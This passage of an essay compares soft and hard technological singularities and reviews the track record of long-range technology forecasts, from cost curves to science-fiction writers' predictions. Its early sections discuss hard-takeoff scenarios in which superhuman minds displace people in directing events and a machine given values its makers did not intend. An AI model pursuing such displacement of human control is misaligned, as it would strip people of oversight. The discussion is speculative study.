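| | Soft singularity | Hard singularity with a soft takeoff | Hard singularity with a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A technology such as printing, and the inventions and institutions that follow it | Intelligence greater than human | Intelligence greater than human |
| Speed | Usually decades or centuries | Years | Days or hours |
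| Who directs events | People | People at first, then increasingly superhuman minds | Superhuman minds, almost from the start |
| Can participants follow it? | Yes, though they cannot tell where it will lead | Perhaps, if they become smarter on the way | Probably not |
| Could anyone explain the result to a person from before? | Yes, given enough time | Disputed | Disputed |

Many people find the third row the most unsettling. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge as saying that humanity would no longer be "at center stage". I. J. Good had imagined a machine that people might still control, but Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

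### Telling a scribe about newspapers

One test, which the last row of the table suggests, is to imagine telling a scribe in Mainz in 1450 about the weekly newspaper that a printer in Strasbourg will start in 1605. The scribe already knows that merchants send each other news by courier, customers pay for written copies, and rulers punish people for writing the wrong things. He needs to learn that a workshop can print hundreds of copies of a page using metal letters. He can then understand that a printer might collect news from several cities, print it weekly, and sell it to subscribers.

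One could test whether the scribe understands how a newspaper works, or is merely repeating what he heard, by asking him questions that the explanation did not answer. If asked what the printer will do when the courier is late, he might say that the printer could print old news or leave a gap. If asked who will want to stop the printer, he might say that any prince whose defeat the newspaper reports probably will.

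A modern newspaper would take longer to explain, because the scribe would have to learn about national elections and companies that pay to advertise beside the news. But he has probably seen a town council and heard traders shouting in the market, so the explanation could start from those. He could understand newspapers once they were explained, even though he could not have predicted them, and a soft singularity requires both.

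A goldfish fails the test because nobody can explain anything to it. The disagreement is about whether people today would be more like the scribe or the goldfish if someone tried to explain a world of superhuman minds to them.

Hanson thinks they would be more like the scribe. He thinks goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have a general language, so a detailed enough explanation could teach them about minds very different from their own. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared the difference between human and superhuman minds to the difference between computers with less and more memory. He thought that belief in a greater difference, like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, was a matter of faith.

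Memory and time can matter a great deal, however. Someone who reads for eight hours a day at two minutes a page would take about eleven years to finish a full explanation of a million pages. A billion pages would take about eleven thousand years, so the reader would die with almost all of it unread, even if every page was clear.

People might understand enough from a superhuman mind's summary, just as passengers understand roughly what an airliner does without knowing how its thousands of parts work. But people might have to take that summary on trust, whereas a scribe who is told about newspapers can check some of what he hears by visiting Gutenberg's workshop.

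In reply to Hanson, Vinge said he increasingly found a less extreme picture of superhuman minds plausible. The conscious part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, but the mind would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would process a vast amount of information unconsciously. A person could imagine being such a creature but might not be able to follow its reasons, since the creature itself would not be conscious of many of them.

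Nobody can run the test on a hard singularity in advance. The scribe's success shows only that the history of printing contains no incomprehensible change.

### Predicting minds that nobody understands

It may be possible to predict a mind without understanding it. In an email discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered whether people would be like insects to their successors. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and some people would try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside people.

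This shows that an event can be incomprehensible but still predictable in some respects. That is only limited reassurance, though. Butterflies inherit their caution from ancestors that lived among large animals for millions of years, and it still does not help them when a farmer ploughs up their meadow. People would meet superhuman minds with no such experience.

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher, sums up the strong version of Vinge's view using Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at least as well as Deep Blue. If the same is true of everything a superhuman mind does, the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

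Ordinary spectators could not predict Deep Blue's moves, but they could predict that it would beat them. They had to know both that it was very good at chess and that it was trying to win. Someone who didn't know what a superhuman mind was trying to do could predict much less, because its ability alone would give little indication of the result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 1998 comment, which Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted. He separated three ideas that he thought Vinge had joined together:

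- verticality, meaning extremely rapid progress;
- superintelligence, meaning minds much more capable than human ones;
- unpredictability, meaning that knowledge of the later world is impossible to obtain.

He doubted that unpredictability would hold even if the other two did. He expected superintelligent beings to spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, economics might predict some of their behaviour. Also, people would create the first of these minds and might be able to choose its values. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people were likely to choose, and work out what a world designed to satisfy each would contain.

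Bostrom admitted that this might be very difficult. Even someone who knew that the universe would be arranged for the greatest possible pleasure might not be able to work out what it would look like or imagine living in it. He also allowed that the creators might make a serious mistake and give the machine values they had not intended. In that case, knowing their wishes would not help predict what the machine would do.

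The forecast about space is uncertain because it assumes that the minds want something more resources would help them get, and that no undiscovered fact makes expansion pointless. It does not require them to share any human values, since extra matter and energy are useful for many purposes. Vinge told Kelly in 1995 that alien civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with, which would explain why nobody has found any. Bostrom rejected that explanation, but neither man had an observed case to support his view.

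Vinge replied to Bostrom that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that if the takeoff was soft, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what they might be like. Such speculation only makes sense if some guesses are better than others. Bostrom had argued similarly that if people could know nothing about the consequences, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well.

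The physicist Michael Nielsen added that forecasters can rule some things out. If relativity is correct, no mind, however intelligent, can send a message faster than light. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable. Such forecasts are reliable because they depend on physics rather than on what anybody wants, but they don't answer most questions about society.

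### Is the stock market a singularity?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that unpredictability is neither special nor new. If a singularity is just a point past which people cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is a permanent, rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. He added that futurists are notoriously bad at prediction anyway.

A reader of his blog replied that both of his examples are partly predictable. Suppose that a share index typically moves up or down by 1 per cent a day, and that each day's movement is independent of the others. Over a year of 250 trading days, the typical movement is then

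√250 × 1 per cent ≈ 16 per cent.

An investor may not know whether the index will rise or fall tomorrow but can still be fairly confident that it will not lose 90% of its value by next year. The reader thought a hard singularity would be different because people could not even predict whether humans would exist afterwards.

Szabo's objection works against anyone who defines a singularity by unpredictability alone. It does not refute Vinge, who defined the singularity by the arrival of superhuman minds and treated unpredictability as a consequence. It also does not make the stock market a soft singularity, because an ordinary day's trading does not transform society.

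In the discussion below his post, Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read. He agreed that such changes were unexpected but refused to call them singularities, because they were complex and happened gradually. The disagreement is partly about the word "singularity", since someone who calls printing a soft singularity can accept everything he says about what happened.

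### Three schools that contradict each other

People often combine different versions of the hard singularity without noticing that they conflict. Yudkowsky distinguishes three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
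| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future strange in a way that new gadgets do not | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits |

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school, Vinge to the event horizon school, and Good and Yudkowsky to the intelligence explosion school. The schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips assumes that smarter minds will not speed up the trend, though the explosion school expects them to. They also assume that people can predict what happens after such minds appear, which the event horizon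 school denies. Those two schools also disagree with each other, because if nothing is predictable after smarter minds appear, nobody can know that they will keep improving until they reach physical limits.

Someone can believe in a soft singularity without accepting any of these schools. The belief is compatible even with the first school's smooth curves, because someone can know when a technology will arrive without knowing what people will do with it.

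### Riding the curve

Vinge told Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" at an AI conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything else Vinge said, but thought the transition would be smooth and clear to anyone taking part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge granted that his own claims might be right but "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

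Moravec's reply is reasonable, but it addresses whether participants can follow a transition as it happens, not whether anyone could explain the result to people at the beginning. The first might be possible without the second. A child who grows up to be a physicist finds the change fairly smooth, because each year's lessons build on those of the year before, but it doesn't follow that anyone could explain quantum mechanics to the child at the age of three.

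It also helps only those who take part. In the interview, Vinge worried that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest. Those left behind would have to deal with minds they could not understand, even if every enhanced person found the experience delightful.

Improving a human mind would presumably also take time, so Moravec's idea requires a soft takeoff. If the transition lasted a hundred hours, few people would have heard about it before it ended. Someone who kept improving might also change beyond recognition. Vinge told Kelly in 1995 that a mind a billion times larger than a person's would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg.

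### A soft takeoff is not a soft singularity

In a "soft takeoff", unlike a "soft singularity", superhuman minds eventually appear, and "soft" refers only to speed. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, listed three possibilities for planning purposes: no singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. The history of printing belongs under "no singularity".

A soft takeoff, meaning a slow one, can still lead to a hard singularity. If superhuman minds took fifty years to replace people in running the world, the change would be slower than the spread of printing to two hundred European cities, but the singularity would still be hard. A new medium that upset politics within five years could be a soft singularity as long as people still directed and understood it.

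Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff because people would have time to influence it, but he compared the start of a hard one to an avalanche. Most of his friends thought a hard takeoff extremely unlikely. He found it plausible partly because the Slammer computer worm had, as he remembered it, reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about twenty minutes. The worm did not have to invent anything, so it only shows how fast software can copy itself. In his 1998 post, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most probable outcome, though he called such betting foolish.

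Max More, a philosopher who also commented in 1998, expected a "surge" instead. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought the kinds of delays that had held up the gains from computers would slow cleverer machines too. Vinge thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. If More was right, the early years of a soft takeoff might look a lot like a soft singularity, with factories and laws changing gradually. Vinge himself said people might disagree about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended.

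The boundary is hardest to draw for groups of people. *Metaman*, by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, described humanity and its machines as a single developing organism. Vinge called this a very "gentle" takeoff, and recalled that an audience member at the 1982 conference had said it happened centuries ago. That remark came more than twenty years before Kelly's and Shalizi's essays.

Sullivan developed the idea in a post to Finney and colleagues, arguing that language, money, writing and law let people form companies that can do things no single mind could grasp. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet Boeing can build one. By that measure, he wrote, the singularity has already happened, although the consciousness involved is not superhuman.

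A company may well count as more intelligent than any of its employees, but it cannot redesign their brains or make them think a thousand times faster. Its engineers can explain each part of an aircraft to one another, and a patient engineer could explain any part to the scribe. Even if companies are superhuman minds, people can question them, sue them and close them down. Sullivan's example therefore fits the definition of a soft singularity much better than that of a hard one.

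## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superhuman minds, but people have been forecasting ordinary technology for long enough that we can check how accurate they were. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the forecast is about a technology's cost or performance, when it will arrive, or how it will affect society. The US National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of something useful. That definition covers cost and arrival but leaves out social effects, which matter most in a soft singularity.

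### Cost

Cost forecasts are the easiest to score because cost is a number and many products have yearly records of it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered such records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting date in the past, they used only the previous six years of costs to predict each later year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

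Their forecasting rule is very simple. It assumes that the cost will go on changing at its recent average rate. To work out how wrong this is likely to be, they treat cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock whose typical size is K, the yearly volatility. Shocks in this model are permanent, so after a shock the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to its earlier path.

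The forecast can therefore go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate as the years pass, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the drift, because he has to estimate it from a limited number of past changes. If he uses m yearly changes, the variance of his error after τ years is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster because the same mistake repeats every year.

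Suppose K is 0.15 and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work from. Five years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is 0.15 × √6.25 ≈ 0.38, so the actual cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of about 1.5. Twenty years ahead, the typical error is 0.15 × √40 ≈ 0.95, or a factor of about 2.6. These are single standard deviations, so about a third of forecasts should miss by more.

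Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors in their data were about twice as large as this formula predicted. The simple model ignores the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, and found that a carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance. In the example, this carry-over raises the two factors to about 1.6 and 3.6.

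Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, so it is more a working correction than a measurement. When they averaged the carry-over observed in each technology's history, they got only 0.25, which fitted the errors less well. Most of the histories are too short to determine which figure is more accurate.

The table applies both versions to a technology that costs 100 today and whose cost has been falling by about 10 per cent a year.

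| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Likely range, simple formula | Likely range, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 42 to 88 | 37 to 99 |
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 66 | 17 to 80 |
| 20 | 14 | 5 to 35 | 4 to 49 |

The ranges are wide, but even after twenty years the upper end is only half today's cost. Solar panels behave much like this example. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

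Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a volatility of 0.24. A twenty-year forecast for such a technology, based on 20 years of data and including the carry-over, would typically be off by a factor of eight. That error is small compared with the predicted fall in cost, which is a factor of about 22,000.

To put a prediction horizon on any of this, one needs a baseline, and the obvious one is that the cost will stay where it is. Under the simple model, the expected squared errors of the two forecasts are

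no change: K²τ + μ²τ²

recent trend: K²τ + K²τ²/m

Both forecasters face the same shocks, so the first terms cancel. Extending the trend does better whenever the size of the drift is greater than K/√m, regardless of the horizon τ. In the example, K/√m is about 0.03 and the drift is 0.10, so extending the trend does better at five, twenty or a hundred years.

The cost of a technology has a prediction horizon only because the technology might stop following the model. Some of the 53 technologies did change course during the period, and the measured errors reflect those changes, but the test doesn't extend beyond twenty years. The price of coal has had no lasting trend over 150 years, only swings by a factor of about three.

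The study also makes forecasting look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond looked at each technology's whole record before deciding whether to include it, and they dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave it out, and for several decades experts forecast American nuclear costs that were about three times too low. In addition, 39 of the 53 technologies in the sample are chemicals, plastics or metals, which are not what people usually have in mind when they talk about a singularity.

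More information about an industry may improve forecasts less than one would hope. Many forecasters prefer Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever made, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts based only on the passage of time. In the great majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

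### Arrival

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and Kahn's biographer, quoted by Coefficient Giving, called it "the fundamental text" of futurology.

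For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists assess the hundred forecasts after the century ended. The panel judged fewer than half to be both good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right. Albright attributes this to falling costs, which made innovation cheaper in that field and so let more people contribute, which in turn sustained the trend. If so, the best forecasts of when technologies would arrive depended on forecasting costs. Someone who foresaw that computing would become thousands of times cheaper could infer a lot about which machines would become practical.

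Elsewhere the list was mostly too ambitious. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), a short look back at Kahn and Wiener, points out that nobody was mining the oceans or living in undersea colonies. Anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more than happened in transport, new materials, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics.

Some of the failures had little to do with engineering. Automated grocery shops were already feasible in 1998, but shoppers didn't want them. Forecasting that a technology will arrive usually means predicting both that somebody will be able to build it and that enough people will want to pay for it, so Kahn and Wiener could be right about the first and still have the forecast counted as wrong.

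It is hard to say whether a score of just under half is good. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 per cent. On that reading the list did badly. A common way to score probabilities is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average the results. A lower score is better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to a hundred events, of which 45 happen, scores

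0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45.

Someone who shrugs and says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Kahn and Wiener would have done better to shrug.

But the list may still have contained useful information. If only one in ten of the innovations that people were discussing in 1967 arrived by 2000, a list on which 45 per cent arrived was much better than a random selection, but if half of them arrived, it was no better. Nobody listed all those innovations at the time, so we have no baseline and cannot calculate a prediction horizon.

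*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a larger study, compared forecasts on nine attributes to find out what makes such forecasts succeed. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking had a statistically significant influence. The effect of distance is unsurprising, but it is more surprising that so little else mattered. Forecasts from government documents, for example, were about as successful as the others.

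Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This seems inconsistent with Kahn and Wiener's record, since most of the innovations they forecast did not appear on time. One possible reason is that a timing error can be measured exactly only after the event has happened, so a study that leaves out pending events leaves out many of the forecasts that expected events far too soon. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers did better than most. Forecasts about robots and other autonomous machines did too, but they found nothing in their data to explain either result.

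### What technology does to society

Fewer people have tried to score predictions about society. The most useful attempt covers three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned it from the research firm Arb and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose these three because he remembered them as the "Big Three". He had searched briefly beforehand and found a few examples of their good and bad predictions, but nothing systematic. Arb ignored their fiction, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions, and paid contractors to score them.

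Karnofsky's tables cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. They give one score for all of a writer's predictions and another for those about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the score for predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture. The table leaves out 69 predictions that the markers found too ambiguous to judge.

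| Writer | Technology alone | Economic and cultural effects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

All three men were less accurate about society than about technology. The gap is modest for Clarke, who made most of the predictions, and large for the other two. This is the most direct evidence available that social effects are harder to foresee than the technologies themselves, but it comes from only three men, and nobody checked whether the two kinds of prediction were equally bold.

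Some forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. He also expected that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by then. But in the same year he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

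Arb also rated how difficult each prediction would have seemed at the time. Heinlein's hard predictions failed much more often, as one would expect, with one right out of 17. But Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their hard predictions than overall. Perhaps they were at their best on hard questions, but it seems at least as likely that markers who already knew the results could not tell what would have looked difficult in 1964.

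The marking involved a lot of judgement. Heinlein predicted that a single network of radar and electronic brains would control all aircraft across the continent. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, but agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected. Heinlein also said in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked that wrong because Heinlein seemed, in context, to mean trips for ordinary passengers, but the reader thought Sputnik, launched eight years later, should count in Heinlein's favour.

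### Why the scores disagree

Karnofsky judges the three writers' collective record to be mediocre but far from hopeless. He has a stake in the answer, since he argues elsewhere that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often reply that nobody can see that far ahead. He is open about this, and he publishes the predictions so that readers can score them themselves.

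A much harsher review started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon was the most accurate, at 10 per cent. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent.

The two reviews mostly cover different people, which explains part of the difference but not all of it, because Kurzweil appears in both. Karnofsky cites two projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of those for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. The 7 per cent figure comes from checking a list that those admirers had cited.

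A single forecaster can therefore score anywhere from 7 to 86 per cent, depending on who chooses the predictions and how much credit near misses get. This makes it unwise to compare hit rates from different studies, but comparing scores within a study is safer. For instance, Kurzweil scored lower on his twenty-year predictions than on his ten-year ones. Since he made both sets in the same year, this is decent evidence that forecasts are less accurate over longer periods.

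The reviewers were also asking different questions, so both could be correct about the same futurist. Karnofsky wanted to know whether a thoughtful person can make interesting predictions about the distant future that have a reasonable chance of coming true, and 40 per cent accuracy is more than enough to show that. The harsher review was about whose methods to trust, and a futurist who is always certain but right only 40 per cent of the time would seriously mislead anyone who relied on them.

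The harsher review better explains how the futurists went wrong. Many applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Like Farmer and Lafond's method, his forecast extrapolated from a recent trend, but he overstated the trend and then assumed it would speed up.

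Dixon's mistake about telephones was different, and shows that a rival invention can make a social forecast wrong even when the cost forecast behind it is right. He predicted, more or less correctly, that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that households would have a lot of them. He was also enthusiastic about mobile phones, and expected people to adopt them faster than they did. But he doesn't seem to have considered that people with mobile phones would need fewer lines at home.

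People who knew one industry well did better. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software business, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right as written. Microsoft's executives described the importance of the internet with some accuracy in memos from the mid-1990s. But the reviewer chose these people from memory, partly because they had been right, so the examples show that some experts can predict well but not how common this is.

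### Politics, and the test nobody has run

Many social effects of a technology depend on politics, as the first newspapers depended on official permission. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades collecting experts' political forecasts, and in his early work the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied experts at an easier task, forecasting things that seldom change. They checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 after 5, 10 and up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. More broadly, they concluded that predictability declines with time, but at a rate that depends on the subject.

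A high accuracy score can be misleading when the subject rarely changes. If only one border in twenty moves during a period, someone who always answers "no change" will be right 95 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the countries. Experts have to beat that figure, so comparing them with generalists is more informative than looking at their raw scores. A forecaster can also be accurate about a slow-moving subject and still miss the rare change that matters most.

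Social effects therefore probably have the shortest prediction horizon of the three targets. Extending the trend in a technology's cost can beat assuming no change for at least twenty years. Forecasts of a technology's arrival over about thirty years have come true roughly half the time, and more often in computing. Predictions about society did worst in the one study that allows a comparison, and they often depend on political decisions, which experts struggled to foresee even five years ahead. Nobody can yet estimate the horizon for social effects in years, because none of the scored predictions about society had a baseline for comparison.

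Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to fill such gaps but mostly explained why he could not. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and the facts needed to score the precise ones may be missing. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and Muehlhauser adds that they often had little incentive to be accurate. Writers on the subject also choose examples to suit their case, listing a few forecasts that came true or a few that failed, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting.

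His remedy is to ask many precise questions in advance, try several methods of answering them, and wait for the outcomes. To do this for the social effects of a general-purpose technology, researchers would have to start while the technology was new, collect probabilities as well as predictions, and record a simple baseline for each question. They would also have to include effects that seemed unlikely at the time, or the test would miss the surprises it was meant to measure.

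Muehlhauser notes that each such experiment takes ten years or more to produce a result. A test of thirty-year forecasts that began in 2026 would finish in 2056. Its five-year results would not be a safe guide to accuracy at thirty years, because Tetlock's experts lost accuracy at different rates on different subjects.

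## Do past surprises show that forecasting has a limit?

Nobody has run a thirty-year test of social forecasts, so anyone who wants to know whether the next great technology will surprise people has to argue from earlier ones. Premise 5 is the argument that because people failed to foresee the effects of past technologies, forecasts that reach beyond the spread of the next one will fail too. Its strength depends on how representative its sample of past technologies is, and writers on the soft singularity did not choose their examples at random.

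### Choosing the surprising cases

Printing appears on these lists because it surprised people. Few writers would build an essay around a machine that did roughly what everyone expected.

Suppose that history contains 100 major technologies and that half of them surprised people. A writer cites each surprising one with probability 0.9 and each unsurprising one with probability 0.1. He will cite about 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second, so the share of surprises among his examples is

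45 ÷ (45 + 5) = 90 per cent,

although the true rate is 50 per cent. The same habit produces an impressive list even when surprises are uncommon.

| Technologies that really surprised people | Surprises among the cited cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 96% |

A reader who knew how strongly the writer favoured surprises could correct for it. In this example, the writer cites surprises nine times as readily as other cases, so the reader would divide the odds by nine. In practice nobody, including the writer, knows the right number.

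Counting surprising technologies rather than surprising effects also exaggerates surprise, because each technology has many effects. If a technology has ten major effects, and people have an independent 80 per cent chance of foreseeing each, the chance that they foresee all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Nearly nine in ten such technologies would then surprise people in some way, even though people foresaw 80 per cent of the effects. Printing could count as either foreseen or surprising, since people expected heresy but apparently not newspapers.

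A fairer method is to choose technologies without regard to how surprising they were, then find out what people expected of each. The economists' list of general-purpose technologies is a possible starting point, because they chose technologies for their breadth of use. It includes both surprising technologies, such as computers, and less surprising ones, such as biotechnology.

### People who saw it coming

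The physicist Leo Szilard is a famous example of foresight. According to AI Impacts, by 1934 he had patented the nuclear chain reaction and anticipated its use in explosives, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. In 1939 he got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits that letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

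Szilard could see so far ahead because most of the forecast followed from physics. Scientists already knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy, and the discovery of the neutron in 1932 had given them a particle that could enter a nucleus easily. Szilard supposed that some element, when struck by one neutron, would release two. Those two would release four, then eight, and after 80 steps there would be

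2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons,

which is about half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. He did not yet know which element would work, and nobody discovered the splitting of uranium until the end of 1938. But anyone who accepted the supposition could work out that the reaction might make a very powerful bomb.

The forecast required few assumptions about society. A government at war would want such a bomb, and the bomb did not depend on subscribers, a postal service or new public habits. Predicting it was therefore much easier than predicting newspapers from the printing press, or the effects of nuclear weapons on politics over the next fifty years.

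Berthold of Henneberg could expect printed heresy because he knew about earlier heresies, whereas the nuclear threat was fairly new. Foresight can come from precedent or understanding a mechanism, and either may be enough when few other people have to invent anything before the effect appears.

Paul Baran's work on computer networks is a less dramatic case. In 1962, at the research organisation RAND, he developed packet switching, which divides messages into small pieces that can take different routes. He wanted military communications to survive a nuclear attack. But according to *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998), Baran recognised early on that the method could lead to a large civilian network. The sponsors of ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, were worse at predicting its use. They intended it for sharing computing power over long distances, but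 by its second year people were using it largely to send each other messages.

These examples also suffer from selection bias, since most of the people who patented ambitious inventions that never worked have been forgotten. But one genuine case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can foresee a disruptive technology.

### Why the past looks predictable afterwards

Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were, whereas selection makes them look less predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on this bias in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003).

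In the first experiment, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending. Each of four other groups read a different ending, presented as fact, though only one of the four was true. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four endings. Fischhoff assigned the students to groups at random, so any difference between the groups' estimates had to come from the ending they had read or from chance.

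Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 per cent. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons across the events and groups, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The report tended to change the odds more when the ending had seemed less likely.

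The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. They read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Asking students to ignore the ending they had read made little difference. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without it, and the probability they gave that ending still rose by 9.2 points. In the third, he asked them to guess the answers of others who did not know the ending, and the probability rose by 8.7 points.

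Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The size of the bias in these experiments is therefore uncertain.

Historians of printing still have good reason to worry about it. Anyone who knows that the Reformation followed will notice Berthold's edict immediately, just as the students noticed the officers' caution. The date proves that Berthold did make the prediction, but a reader in 1485 would have met it among many other warnings, without knowing which to take seriously.

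Selection and hindsight bias pull in opposite directions, but they need not cancel out. In the earlier example, 45 of the 50 cited cases were real surprises. If hindsight leads a historian to judge a fifth of those foreseeable, he counts 36 surprises, or 72 per cent of the list. He would arrive at the true rate of 50 per cent only if he happened to misjudge 20 of the 45.

Fischhoff thought hindsight bias also stops people from learning. Someone who believes newspapers were an obvious consequence of the printing press will never discover that his own way of forecasting would have missed them.

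### Does the argument refute itself?

Premise 5 is itself a forecast based on history, which creates a logical problem that a better sample would not solve. If history cannot guide forecasts about the next great technology, it cannot show that the technology will surprise anyone.

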